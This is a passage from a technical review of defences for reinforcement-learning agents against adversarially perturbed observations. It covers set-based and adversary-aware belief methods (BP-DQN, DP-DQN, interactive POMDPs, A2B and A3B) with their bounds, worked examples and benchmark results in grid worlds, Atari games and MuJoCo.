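Control engineers developed this kind of belief in the late 1960s under the name set-membership estimation. Schweppe (1968), in *Recursive state estimation*, considered linear systems whose disturbances and measurement errors are unknown except for a limit on their size. His estimate of the state is a set, and because the smallest correct set is usually impractical to compute, he used an ellipsoid that always contains the true state. His motivating problem was tracking an evasive target, an opponent that controlled its own movement but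 not the sensor.

In *Sets of possible states of linear systems given perturbed observations*, Witsenhausen (1968) showed how to compute each set of possible states from the previous set and the latest observation. He noted that the set plays the same role as the posterior distribution does when errors are random. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) compared two kinds of limit on the errors. They credit Witsenhausen with the approach and Schweppe with the use of ellipsoids.

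If the limit applies to a weighted total of squared errors over the whole run, the set of possible states is exactly an ellipsoid. Its centre follows the same equations as the Kalman filter, the standard Bayesian method for linear systems with Gaussian noise. Observations that disagree with the predictions shrink the ellipsoid, because the errors must already have used up part of the allowed total. If the limit applies separately at each moment, as the $\epsilon$ of an SA-MDP does, the set is generally not an ellipsoid, and Bertsekas and Rhodes could only find an ellipsoid that contains it.

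In another paper, Bertsekas and Rhodes studied how to control a system so that it reaches a target region under the worst combination of disturbances and measurement errors. Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2022), in *Approximate Information States for Worst-case Control of Uncertain Systems*, show that in such problems a controller can plan using the set of possible states instead of its full memory and still be optimal. Their result assumes that all disturbances are bounded but have no known probabilities. In an SA-MDP, the transitions have known probabilities, and the starting states may too. Planning with only the set discards these probabilities.

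### Pessimistic Q-learning

Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates $Q(s, a)$, the discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. In Sun and Zheng's pessimistic version, the agent picks the action with the best worst case over its set:

$$\pi(M) = \arg\max_{a} \min_{s \in M} Q(s, a).$$

In the basic version, $M$ is the whole ball $B_\epsilon(\hat s)$ around the current observation. Each training step has three parts.

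1. A simulated attacker that knows the agent's policy looks at the true state $s$ and shows the observation in $B_\epsilon(s)$ that leads to the action with the lowest $Q$ value in $s$.
2. The agent applies the rule to that observation, except that it sometimes acts at random in order to explore.
3. The algorithm sees the reward and the true next state $s'$. It moves $Q(s, a)$ toward $R(s, a) + \gamma Q(s', a')$, where $a'$ is the action the agent would take in $s'$ under attack.

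Training therefore requires the true states, but the trained agent needs only observations. Sun and Zheng argue that this approach makes training consistent with how the agent is later used. Earlier defences based the agent's actions on true states during training and on perturbed states afterwards.

Replacing the ball with the updated set $M_t$ makes the agent less cautious, sometimes much less. In the three-state example, where the adversary can show any state, an agent that knows its starting state begins with a set containing only that state. Because the transitions are deterministic, the set always contains only the true state, and the agent earns the full 100 whatever it observes.

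An agent that doesn't know its starting state keeps all three states in its set forever. The rule then gives the same action at every step, and the agent can guarantee at most 33 from every state. The secret random choice among three plans in the previous section guarantees about twice as much, but the rule can't produce it because it always chooses the same action for a given set.

### A bound on the loss

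Sun and Zheng prove a bound for a simplified algorithm that knows the MDP and updates all the $Q$ values in rounds. It uses the whole ball around each observation. Let $Q^*$ be the best values without an attack, and let $Q^{(n)}$ be the values that the policy from round $n$ achieves against the attacker's reply. As $n$ grows, the largest difference between $Q^*$ and $Q^{(n)}$ is eventually at most

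$$\frac{1+\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2} \cdot 2\epsilon\gamma \Big( l_r + l_p |S| \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \Big),$$

or arbitrarily close to it. Here $l_r$ and $l_p$ are the fastest rates at which rewards and transition probabilities change with the state, $|S|$ is the number of states, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest reward. The $2\epsilon$ appears because the observation can be $\epsilon$ away from the true state, and the worst state in the ball can be another $\epsilon$ away from the observation.

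The bound shows that the loss vanishes as $\epsilon$ goes to zero, but it is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, even if the transition probabilities didn't depend on the state, the bound would be below the largest possible loss only if rewards changed by less than about 0.25% of $R_{\max}$ over a distance of $\epsilon$. In the corridor, neighbouring cells lead to different next cells with certainty, so $l_p$ is 1 and the bound is far above the largest possible loss. The bound also doesn't cover the neural networks in the experiments.

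### Approximating the set with neural networks

When the state is continuous and has many dimensions, an agent can't compute the exact set. Sun and Zheng replace it with a few guesses at the true state. They then use a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates $Q$, to choose the action whose lowest estimated value across those guesses is highest.

Sun and Zheng's method for agents that observe a few coordinates is belief-enriched pessimistic DQN (BP-DQN). It combines a particle filter, which represents a belief as many weighted guesses, with a recurrent neural network that learns to update the guesses from past observations and actions. They trained the network on 30 runs in which both the agent and the attacker acted at random. At each step, it proposes 30 possible true states. All 30 may be wrong, so the proof that the agent never excludes the true state no longer applies. A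 deliberate attack may also look quite different from the random ones in training.

For agents that observe images, DP-DQN (diffusion-assisted pessimistic DQN) uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to produce realistic images by removing noise in small steps. DP-DQN applies some of these steps to each observed screen and takes four cleaned-up versions as its set of possible states. Unlike BP-DQN, it uses no history.

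This purification works because the usual attacks produce screens that can't occur in the game. In *Pong*, for example, a white bar always has a brightness of 236 out of 255. An attack that can change each pixel by up to 15 levels shifts the bar's brightness to values between 221 and 251, and a model trained on clean screens can undo the change. Sun and Zheng note that the approach would work less well on coordinates, since a shifted position usually looks as valid as the true one.

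### Results in a grid world

Sun and Zheng tested BP-DQN on a 10-by-10 map with walls, where the agent observes its two coordinates and moves half a unit at a time. The reward is 200 for reaching the gold, −50 for hitting the bomb, and −1 for each step. A run ends after 100 steps, so an agent that finds neither scores −100. The next table gives average scores over ten runs. The attacks use $\epsilon = 0.5$, the length of one move. In this experiment, PGD searches for the observation that leads the agent to take the action with the lowest $Q$ value.

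| Agent | No attack | PGD | MinBest | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no defence | 156.5 | −53 | 98.2 | −35.9 |
| SA-DQN | 20.8 | −100 | −100 | −67.8 |
| WocaR-DQN | −63 | −63.2 | −63.2 | −63.2 |
| BP-DQN | 163 | 176 | 114 | 177.2 |

SA-DQN, a defence by Zhang and colleagues (2020), trains the agent to act similarly on neighbouring observations, and WocaR-DQN adds an estimate of the worst-case reward. Both did badly even without an attack, so the undefended DQN is a better baseline. BP-DQN does much better than DQN under PGD and PA-AD. Under MinBest, their averages are 114 and 98.2 with standard deviations above 100, so ten runs are too few to tell which is better.

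The experiments also tested each half of the method on its own. Under the same PGD attack, the agent scored 176 with both halves, 45.7 with the learned belief only, and −71 with worst-case choice only, which was no better than having no defence.

The comparison is imperfect, however. To test worst-case choice alone, Sun and Zheng took the trained BP-DQN agent and gave it random points from the ball in place of its usual guesses. An agent trained from the start to use the whole ball might do better. The version with only the belief used an ordinary DQN and a single guess.

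### Results in Atari games

In the Atari tests, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 1 or 15 of its 255 brightness levels. The attack scores below are for PA-AD, and the scores without an attack come from agents trained for the smaller limit. Radial-DQN, another defence, adds a penalty during training for vulnerability to attacks. DP-DQN-O uses a standard diffusion model, and DP-DQN-F uses a faster version that needs fewer steps.

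| Agent | *Pong*, no attack | *Pong*, 1 level | *Pong*, 15 levels | *Freeway*, no attack | *Freeway*, 1 level | *Freeway*, 15 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no defence | 21 | −18.2 | −21 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | −20 | 30 | 20.1 | 0 |
| WocaR-DQN | 21 | 21 | −21 | 31.2 | 24.9 | 21.6 |
| Radial-DQN | 21 | 21 | −19 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 21.6 |
| DP-DQN-O | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.3 | 28.8 | 28.6 | 28.8 |
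| DP-DQN-F | 20.8 | 18.6 | 18.2 | 31.2 | 30.8 | 28.9 |

Radial-DQN does better than either version of DP-DQN against small perturbations, but only DP-DQN keeps most of its score against large ones. WocaR-DQN scores 21.6 in *Freeway*, but Sun and Zheng found that the agent had learned to walk forward regardless of the screen, so the score is not a sign of partial robustness.

Worst-case choice contributes little to these results. In *Pong*, with a limit of 15 levels, an ordinary DQN that acted on a single purified screen scored 18.8 under PA-AD, compared with 19.3 for the full method, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Worst-case choice without purification scored −21, the lowest possible.

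Success therefore depends mostly on whether the diffusion model can recover the true screen. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from largely the same group, argues that such defences succeed because the attacks barely change an image's meaning, and shows that DP-DQN fails against an attack that does change it.

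### The costs of using a set

The exact update treats all possible events alike, however unlikely. Suppose a move in the corridor fails once in a million steps. An agent that knows only that it is in cell 5 or 6 could then be in cell 5, 6 or 7 after its next move, and a report of cell 6 rules out none of them. If the agent prepares for the worst of the three, it may give up a lot to guard against an event that almost never happens.

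The exact update also requires a correct $\epsilon$. Suppose the agent starts in cell 4, sees a truthful report, and moves to cell 5. If the adversary can shift reports by two cells and now reports 7, an agent that assumes a limit of one keeps only cell 6 and wrongly excludes cell 5. Later truthful reports will never correct this error, because each one is only a cell away from where the agent believes it is. In other cases the set becomes empty, which shows that an assumption was wrong. Choosing a larger $\epsilon$ for safety makes the agent less certain. With a limit of two, the reports 4 and 6 leave four possible cells, compared with two under a limit of one.

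Outside artificial examples, there may be no single correct value of $\epsilon$. In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) observe that researchers often choose $\epsilon$ by experiment and apply the same value to every dimension of the state. Chen, Liu and Katz tested *Hopper*, a simulated one-legged robot, by adding 0.4 to one measurement at a time. The average score was 3548 without a shift, 3584 when they shifted the torso's angle, and 415 when they shifted its angular velocity.

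DP-DQN avoids part of this problem. Sun and Zheng trained it with a limit of one level and tested the same policy with limits of up to 15. However, they adjusted the purification to the test. DP-DQN-O used 10 denoising steps for small attacks and 30 for large ones, and in *Pong* they tuned DP-DQN-F's settings to each attack. They report that extra steps don't lower the score, so a user who didn't know the limit could choose a high number of steps.

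The extra steps make these methods slower than SA-DQN. In *Pong*, DP-DQN-O processes 6.6 frames per second and DP-DQN-F processes 93, compared with 502 for SA-DQN. In the grid world, BP-DQN processes 192 frames per second, about a third of SA-DQN's speed.

Both methods also need a training environment without an attacker, where the algorithm can see the true states. To avoid this requirement, Sun and Zheng tried training the policy under attack, using estimates in place of the true states, though they still trained the belief network or diffusion model on a small amount of clean data. They describe the resulting drop in performance as small. That is fair for *Freeway*, where most scores fell by less than 3 points, but in the grid world BP-DQN's score fell from 163 to 102 without an attack, from 176 to 56 under the stronger PGD attack, and from 177 to 13 under the stronger PA-AD attack.

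## Beliefs weighted by what an adversary would want

An agent that keeps a set of possible states treats them all alike. If an adversary chose the observation to do harm, the agent can work out which states would have given the adversary a reason to show that observation, and give those states more weight.

In the corridor from the previous section, a report may be off by one cell, and cell 7 has a door. Turning is worth 10 in cell 7 and −2 elsewhere, and walking on is worth 3. Suppose the agent turns only when the report is 7, and the adversary knows this. In cells 6 and 8, the adversary reports 7, so the agent turns where there is no door. In cell 7, it reports 6 or 8, so the agent walks past the door. A report of 7 is therefore evidence against cell 7. If all cells were equally likely beforehand, the agent should assign probability one half to each of cells 6 and 8, and zero to cell 7.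 Under uniform noise, it should assign one third to each of the three cells.

The likelihood in Bayes' rule comes from the adversary's aim, but the result also depends on how often an adversary is active. If one is active with probability $q$ and reports are otherwise true, the belief in cell 7 after a report of 7 is $(1-q)/(1+q)$. Turning is then the better choice if $q$ is below about 41%.

But an agent that reasons this way behaves differently, and an adversary that expects the new behaviour will choose different reports.

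### Interactive POMDPs and their regress

The general model for such reasoning is the interactive POMDP, which first appeared in 2005. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) replaces the set of states $S$ with $S \times M$, where $M$ contains possible models of the other agent. A model can be as simple as a fixed probability for each action. An intentional model gives the other agent its own beliefs and rewards and assumes that it acts optimally.

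When the other agent is an adversary that sees the state $s$ and picks the report $\hat s$, the correction step becomes

$$b_{\hat s}(s, m) = \frac{P(\hat s \mid s, m)\, b(s, m)}{\eta}.$$

If $m$ is an intentional model, $P(\hat s \mid s, m)$ is uniform over the reports $\hat s$ that are best for that adversary in state $s$ and zero for all others. Because the belief covers models as well as states, the agent also learns what kind of adversary it faces.

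Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this with treating the other agent as noise. In their version of the tiger problem, a second agent may open a door, after which the tiger's position is random again. The noise model assumes this happens with probability 0.2 per turn. After hearing the tiger on the left twice, the agent then assigns probability 0.953 to "left" instead of 0.970, and it expects a reward of 4.8 from opening the right-hand door instead of 6.7. It also can't improve its estimate of the other agent's habits, because the noise rate is fixed.

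An intentional model of the adversary may contain a model of the agent, which may contain a model of the adversary, and so on. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop this nesting at a finite level. A level-0 agent treats the other agent's actions as noise, and agents at higher levels reason about opponents at lower levels. The table applies these levels to the corridor, assuming that each player expects an opponent exactly one level below and that all cells are equally likely.

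| Player | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Level-0 agent, which expects rare random errors | Turns only on a report of 7 |
| Level-1 adversary | Reports 7 in cells 6 and 8, and 6 or 8 in cell 7 |
| Level-2 agent | Turns on a report of 6 or 8, but not on 7 |
| Level-3 adversary | Reports 7 in cell 7, 6 in cells 5 and 6, and 8 in cells 8 and 9 |
| Level-4 agent | Turns only on a report of 7 |

The level-4 agent behaves exactly like the level-0 agent, so further levels repeat the cycle. A level-2 agent that meets a level-3 adversary acts wrongly in every cell from 5 to 9. An agent that considers the level-1 and level-3 adversaries equally likely gains nothing from knowing their motives, because after a report of 7 it assigns probability one third to each of cells 6, 7 and 8, as it would under uniform noise.

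Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi acknowledge that a finite-level agent may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. They connect this to an impossibility result similar to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, because a perfect agent would have to model how its opponent models it. An equilibrium strategy avoids this circularity by randomising, but it gives up any gain from predicting a particular opponent.

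The method also takes a lot of computation. With $M$ models at each level, solving a level-$l$ problem means solving on the order of $M^l$ POMDPs, or about 1,000 for ten models and three levels. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) attributes the difficulty to the huge space of states and beliefs, the exponential growth in the number of plans as the horizon gets longer, and the nesting, which makes both worse. The sampling method in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces the resources needed to represent the beliefs but not the number of plans.

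### An adversary that prefers harm but doesn't insist on the worst

A perfectly rational adversary also makes the belief fragile. If the agent is slightly wrong about the adversary's aims, it may give the true state a probability of zero. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, define an adversary that leads to less extreme probabilities. Let $p(\hat s \mid s)$ be the noise an engineer would expect without an adversary, and let

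$$\bar Q(s, \hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\, Q(s, a)$$

be the agent's expected value if it is in state $s$ and sees $\hat s$. The adversary picks the report probabilities $\nu$ that minimise

$$\sum_{\hat s} \nu(\hat s \mid s)\, \bar Q(s, \hat s) + \alpha D(\nu \,\|\, p),$$

where $\alpha$ is the price of departing from the expected noise. Nakanishi and colleagues allow other measures of departure too, but with the Kullback-Leibler divergence the solution is

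$$\nu(\hat s \mid s) = \frac{p(\hat s \mid s)\, e^{-\bar Q(s, \hat s)/\alpha}}{\eta_s},$$

where $\eta_s$ makes the probabilities of all reports from $s$ sum to 1. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, this becomes the worst-case attack, and as $\alpha$ grows it becomes ordinary noise. For the agent that turns only on a report of 7, with $p$ uniform over the three possible reports, the belief in cell 7 after that report is 0 for a tiny $\alpha$, 9% for $\alpha = 5$, 30% for $\alpha = 50$ and one third in the limit.

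The noise $p$ can extend beyond a fixed distance $\epsilon$. If it is Gaussian, for example, the adversary can make large perturbations but incurs a larger penalty for them.

Nakanishi and colleagues use $\nu$ to attack and train agents, not to infer states. But $\nu$ is an observation kernel, so an agent that knew $\alpha$ and $p$ could multiply $\nu$ by its predicted belief $\bar b(s)$ to get a proper posterior. Simpler rules can be judged against this posterior.

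### From regret to adversarial counterfactual error

The most developed method that uses adversary-aware beliefs grew out of a defence based on regret. Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, define regret as the value a policy would have if the observation were true, minus its value under attack. Minimising the largest regret over all adversaries is impractical, so their method, regret-based adversarial defence (RAD), adds up a simpler quantity over time:

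$$\delta_{\text{RAD}}(\hat s) = R(\hat s, \pi(\hat s)) - \min_{s \in B_\epsilon(\hat s)} R(s, \pi(\hat s)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\delta_{\text{RAD}}(\hat s')\big].$$

At each step, this measure compares the reward for the chosen action in the observed state with the lowest reward the same action could earn in any nearby state. A policy with a low total difference leaves room for error, like a driver who keeps enough distance from other cars to allow for a faulty distance sensor.

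One experiment shows why the harm from a wrong action matters more than how often wrong actions happen. In a highway simulator, all the agents scored about 22 without an attack. With the defence RADIAL, which trains the policy to act alike on similar observations, only 5% of attempted attacks changed the agent's action, but the score fell to 4.2. With a version of RAD that also trains against a hierarchy of adversaries, 60% of attempts changed the agent's action, but it still scored 20.1. These figures come from an example set with six to eight attacks for each method, so their exact values mean little.

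RAD's formula takes a minimum over nearby states, so it uses the worst one however unlikely it is. In their later paper (ICLR 2025), Belaire and colleagues replace this minimum with an average over a belief about the true state. They define the adversarial counterfactual error (ACoE) as $V(\hat s) - U(b)$, where $V(\hat s)$ is the policy's value if the observation is true and there is no attack, and $U(b)$ is its value under attack, given the belief $b$.

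In the three-state example, the policy that trusts its observations has an ACoE of 100 against an adversary that always deceives it, while the coin-toss policy has an ACoE of 0. Minimising ACoE alone would therefore favour a policy that ignores its observations, and Belaire and colleagues also aim for a high value.

### The cumulative surrogate and its error bound

Computing $U(b)$ requires the adversary's strategy and the transition probabilities. Belaire and colleagues replace ACoE with a running total of reward gaps, cumulative ACoE (C-ACoE):

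$$\delta(\hat s, b) = R(\hat s, a) - \sum_s b(s) R(s, a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(\hat s', b')\big],$$

where $a$ is the policy's action, $\hat s'$ is the next observation and $b'$ is the next belief.

To see what this leaves out, subtract the equation for $U$ from the equation for $V$. The difference contains the reward gap and the discounted future error, as C-ACoE does, plus one more term:

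$$\gamma \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\hat s' \sim T(\cdot \mid \hat s, a)}[V(\hat s')] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat s' \sim P(\cdot \mid b, a)}[V(\hat s')] \Big).$$

The first expectation assumes that the world moves on from the observed state. The second uses the observations that the agent will really receive under attack. If the total variation distance between these two distributions is never more than $\Xi$, and $V$ lies between 0 and $K$, the term is at most $\gamma K \Xi$ in size. Adding it up over all future steps gives the theorem

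$$\big| V(\hat s) - U(b) - \delta(\hat s, b) \big| \le \frac{\gamma K \Xi}{1 - \gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $K$ can be 100, which makes the bound $9{,}900\,\Xi$. Since ACoE can't exceed 100, the bound is informative only if $\Xi$ is below about 0.01. In the corridor, $\Xi$ can be 1, because neighbouring cells never lead to the same cell.

A second theorem suits such problems better because it takes into account how far apart the outcomes are. It assumes that $V$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and that states within $\epsilon$ of each other lead to next-state distributions within $\xi$ of each other. Here the distance between distributions is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. The error is then at most

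$$\frac{\gamma L (\xi + \epsilon)}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the world preserves distances, so that $\xi = \epsilon$, this bound is informative when a shift of $\epsilon$ changes the value by less than about 0.5 out of 100. This condition may hold on an open road but not at the edge of a cliff.

Both theorems also assume that $b$ is the correct belief for the adversary's actual strategy. The rules that Belaire and colleagues use in practice only approximate that belief, so neither theorem covers the trained agents.

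### Training with PPO

Belaire and colleagues train most of their agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). This standard algorithm makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected, while limiting how much the policy can change in one update. The amount by which an action beat expectations is called its advantage. Their version works as follows:

1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
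2. At each time step, compute the discounted reward from there on, and the discounted total of the reward gaps.
3. Subtract $\lambda$ times the total gap from the estimated advantage of the action.
4. Update the policy with PPO, and update two further networks that predict the reward and the gap.

In a continuous state space, the algorithm estimates each gap from ten random points within 0.1 of the observation. It needs a reward for each point, although the agent hasn't visited them. Computing these rewards is simple for a robot whose reward depends on its measured speed, but harder for a video-game screen with altered pixels.

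The main version's belief depends only on the current observation and is used only during training. The trained PPO agent acts by feeding the observation to its policy network, without computing a belief. For Atari games, a similar method based on DQN picks the action with the highest $Q(\hat s, a) - \lambda\,\delta(\hat s, a)$, using two learned networks.

The weight $\lambda$ has a simple interpretation. If C-ACoE equals ACoE, the training objective is

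$$V - \lambda (V - U) = (1 - \lambda) V + \lambda U,$$

which is the average value if an attack occurs in a fraction $\lambda$ of runs. Belaire and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.2. In the three-state example, the trusting policy then scores 80 and the coin toss 50, so the objective selects a policy that earns nothing under attack. This is reasonable if attacks are rare, but it isn't a worst-case guarantee.

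In HalfCheetah, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the agent's score both with and without an attack. The undefended agent scored 5794 without an attack and 1491 under MAD. The scores were 5620 and 4897 with $\lambda = 0.1$, and 4286 and 4021 with $\lambda = 0.5$.

### The belief rules A2B and A3B

Adversary-aware belief estimation (A2B) gives more weight to states in which the policy would have acted differently. For each $s$ within $\epsilon$ of the observation,

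$$b(s) = \frac{e^{D(\pi(s) \,\|\, \pi(\hat s))}}{\sum_{s'} e^{D(\pi(s') \,\|\, \pi(\hat s))}},$$

where $\pi(s)$ stands for the policy's action probabilities in $s$ and the sum runs over the same neighbourhood. The divergence in the exponent is the one that MAD maximises, so A2B weights each state by how well the observation would serve as a MAD attack on it.

Suppose there are two actions and three candidate states. The observed state is X, where the policy's action probabilities are (0.9, 0.1). They are (0.8, 0.2) in Y and (0.1, 0.9) in Z. The divergences are 0 for X, 0.044 for Y and 1.758 for Z. Their exponentials are 1, 1.045 and 5.800, which normalize to weights of about 13%, 13% and 74%.

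Adversary-attack-aware belief estimation (A3B) also asks whether the adversary had something better to show. It first runs a 50-step PGD search from each candidate state $s$ to find a strong attack $\nu(s)$, then scores the state by

$$z(s) = \frac{D(\pi(\hat s) \,\|\, \pi(s))}{D(\pi(\nu(s)) \,\|\, \pi(s))}, \qquad b(s) = \frac{e^{z(s)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{z(s')}}.$$

A score near 1 means the observation is about as effective as the best attack the search found. A low score means an adversary in that state would probably have shown a different observation.

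Suppose the best attack on Z is to show X, and the best attack on Y is to show Z. The scores are then 0 for X, 0.03 for Y and 1 for Z, and the weights are 21%, 22% and 57%. The next table compares the rules. Its last column shows the reward gap for an action that earns 1 in X, 0.9 in Y and 0 in Z.

| Rule | Weight of X | Weight of Y | Weight of Z | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.37 |
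| A3B | 21% | 22% | 57% | 0.59 |
| A2B | 13% | 13% | 74% | 0.75 |
| Worst state only (RAD) | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |

### How the rules differ from a Bayesian belief

Neither rule includes a prior or the transition probabilities. Suppose the adversary is the soft one described above, but measures harm by A2B's divergence, with $\alpha = 1$ and all three states available as reports. If the states are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives weights of 14%, 20% and 66%, fairly close to A2B's. They differ because A2B leaves out $\eta_s$, which accounts for the other reports the adversary could have made. But if the agent's last position made X 90% likely and the others 5% each, the correct weights are 75%, 6% and 19%, while A2B still gives X only 13%.

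Both rules also assume that someone is always attacking. The divergence between the observed state and itself is zero, so no other state can have a lower weight than the observed one, even though that is the true state when there is no attack. With equal priors and an adversary active only 10% of the time, the belief in X should be 92%. Belaire and colleagues criticise game-theoretic methods for assuming a constant adversary, but their own belief rules make the same assumption. Only the small value of $\lambda$ limits the effect.

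Like MAD, both rules ignore whether changing the action does harm, so they may give a high weight to a state that an adversary would gain nothing by disguising. The earlier highway experiment, in which RAD often changed its action with little harm, shows this problem. Belaire and colleagues mention the reliance on divergence as a limitation. They report that their chosen divergence worked better than the distance between states, other divergences or the minimum reward, but give no scores for these alternatives.

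A3B's scores lie between 0 and 1 if the PGD search finds the strongest attack, so no state can have more than $e$ (about 2.7) times the weight of another. With ten sampled states, the largest possible weight is 23%, compared with 10% under uniform noise. A2B has no such limit. If a robot's policy draws a motor command from a normal distribution, a state that shifts the mean by five standard deviations has a divergence of 12.5 and about 270,000 times the weight of the observed state.

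The belief used to train the policy also depends on the policy itself. If the agent learned to use the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) in Z as well as in X, A2B's weight for Z would fall from 74% to about 33% and the reward gap would halve, even though the preferred action still earns nothing in Z. The agent could reduce its measured error by making the same mistake in both states. The ordinary reward term discourages this, because the agent loses reward whenever it is really in Z. If the policy acts identically throughout the neighbourhood, A3B's score becomes zero divided by zero, so the program needs a special rule. Belaire and colleagues don't prove that the policy and the belief converge together.

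Another version adds memory by applying A3B to pairs of successive states and feeding both observations to a recurrent network. In HalfCheetah, the score under MAD rose only from 4986 to 5002. The weights on the pairs still don't account for the transition probabilities. In the corridor, reports of 4 and then 6 allow nine pairs of cells. Only two are possible for an agent that moves one cell to the right, but the rule gives weight to all nine. Ten samples per observation give 100 pairs, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the history.

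### Results without and with an attack

Belaire and colleagues compared their rules with undefended agents, RADIAL, RAD and WocaR. They also tested Protected, which adapts to its attacker between runs and which the next section covers. Each score is an average over five trained policies with 50 runs each. They limited perturbations to 0.15 for MAD attacks and 0.1 for PGD attacks.

| Task | Attack | No defence | RADIAL | WocaR | RAD | A2B | A3B |
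|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | None | 24.8 | 28.6 | 21.5 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Highway | MAD | 13.6 | 2.4 | 6.2 | 20.6 | 23.1 | 23.2 |
| Highway | PGD | 15.2 | 15.0 | 6.2 | 20.0 | 20.8 | 22.6 |
| *Pong* | None | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| *Pong* | MAD | −20 | 11 | 18.7 | 14 | 20.1 | 20.8 |
| *Pong* | PGD | −19 | 21 | 20 | 14 | 21 | 21 |
| *Freeway* | None | 29 | 33.2 | 31.2 | 33.2 | 33.2 | 33.2 |
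| *Freeway* | MAD | 4 | 29 | 19.8 | 30 | 30.1 | 31 |
| *Freeway* | PGD | 2 | 24 | 28.1 | 27.7 | 30.8 | 31.1 |

For the simulated robots of the MuJoCo benchmark, the table shows MAD and PA-AD, which plans ahead.

| Task | Attack | No defence | RADIAL | WocaR | RAD | A2B | A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | None | 4128 | 3737 | 3136 | 3473 | 3710 | 3766 |
| Hopper | MAD | 1110 | 2401 | 1510 | 2783 | 3240 | 3370 |
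| Hopper | PA-AD | 167 | 2288 | 2387 | 2403 | 2441 | 2580 |
| Walker | None | 5002 | 5251 | 4594 | 4743 | 4760 | 5341 |
| Walker | MAD | 680 | 3895 | 3928 | 3922 | 4636 | 5025 |
| Walker | PA-AD | 427 | 3703 | 3895 | 3864 | 3997 | 4931 |
| HalfCheetah | None | 5794 | 4724 | 5220 | 4426 | 5192 | 5538 |
| HalfCheetah | MAD | 1491 | 4008 | 3530 | 4240 | 4855 | 4986 |
| HalfCheetah | PA-AD | −388 | 3441 | 4148 | 4233 | 4393 | 4478 |
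| Ant | None | 5620 | 5841 | 5421 | 4780 | 5511 | 5580 |
| Ant | MAD | 1288 | 3210 | 3520 | 3647 | 3824 | 4071 |
| Ant | PA-AD | −121 | 2567 | 2779 | 2756 | 2821 | 3205 |

A3B has or ties for the best score under attack in every row, and it usually loses little when there is no attack. Its lead over RAD is large in Walker but only 6 to 7% in Hopper and HalfCheetah under PA-AD. A3B also tolerates attacks beyond the limit of 0.1 used in training. In HalfCheetah, its score under MAD was 4907 at a limit of 0.2 and 3896 at 0.3.

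The comparison with RAD suggests that averaging over nearby states works better than assuming the worst one, but it doesn't show that the improvement comes from reasoning about the adversary's motives. Showing that would require testing the same training method with uniform weights, and Belaire and colleagues don't report such a test. Two of their findings make it important. A3B did better than A2B although its weights are closer to uniform, and the number of sampled neighbours made no significant difference. They attribute the second finding to the exponential weights favouring extreme values, but A3B's weights can't become very extreme.

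The PA-AD attacks may also have been weaker than they could have been. PA-AD should find more damaging observations than MAD, but WocaR scored higher under PA-AD than under MAD in both Hopper and HalfCheetah. Belaire and colleagues trained each attacker for 500 runs. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) tested WocaR in HalfCheetah with a perturbation limit of 0.15. WocaR's score of 3245 under MAD is close to the 3530 in the table, but its scores under two versions of PA-AD, 2643 and 1566, are well below the table's 4148. A3B might also score lower against better-trained attackers.

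There are also smaller inconsistencies. In the comparison with the memory version, the highway scores without an attack are 25.8 instead of 23.8 for the A3B agent and 28.8 instead of 24.8 for the undefended agent. The highway score of 22.6 under PGD has a standard deviation of 14.1, so A3B's lead over RAD there is uncertain.

### Training against the soft adversary

In a 2025 paper, Nakanishi and colleagues turn their soft adversary into a training method. Earlier methods trained an agent and an adversary in turn, each with its own runs in the environment. Nakanishi and colleagues prove that, for a fixed agent policy, the soft adversary's value is the negative of the agent's value under attack. Their algorithm can therefore derive the adversary from the agent's value estimates, without extra runs.

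Nakanishi and colleagues built two versions of their method on soft actor-critic, an algorithm that can reuse old experience. VALT-SOFT learns the exponential distribution given earlier. With a fixed probability, VALT-EPS shows the agent the worst observation it can find, and otherwise it draws one at random from the permitted range. They relate their objective to a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often but not always. They suggest that this makes training more stable than searching for an exact equilibrium.

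In HalfCheetah, VALT-EPS averaged at least 4647 under each of the attacks, while an undefended soft actor-critic agent fell to −51. In Ant, the lowest average for VALT-SOFT was 2757 after 3 million training steps. An older defence that makes the policy act similarly on neighbouring observations had a higher lowest average, 3196, but took 10 million steps. That kind of defence also had the best worst-case score in Walker. Training VALT-SOFT only on attacked observations failed in Ant because the agent became too pessimistic, but mixing in an equal share of clean observations generally worked well.

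Nakanishi and colleagues don't test A2B or A3B, and they use smaller perturbation limits for Hopper and Walker than Belaire and colleagues do for MAD. No independent test of either belief rule seems to have appeared yet.

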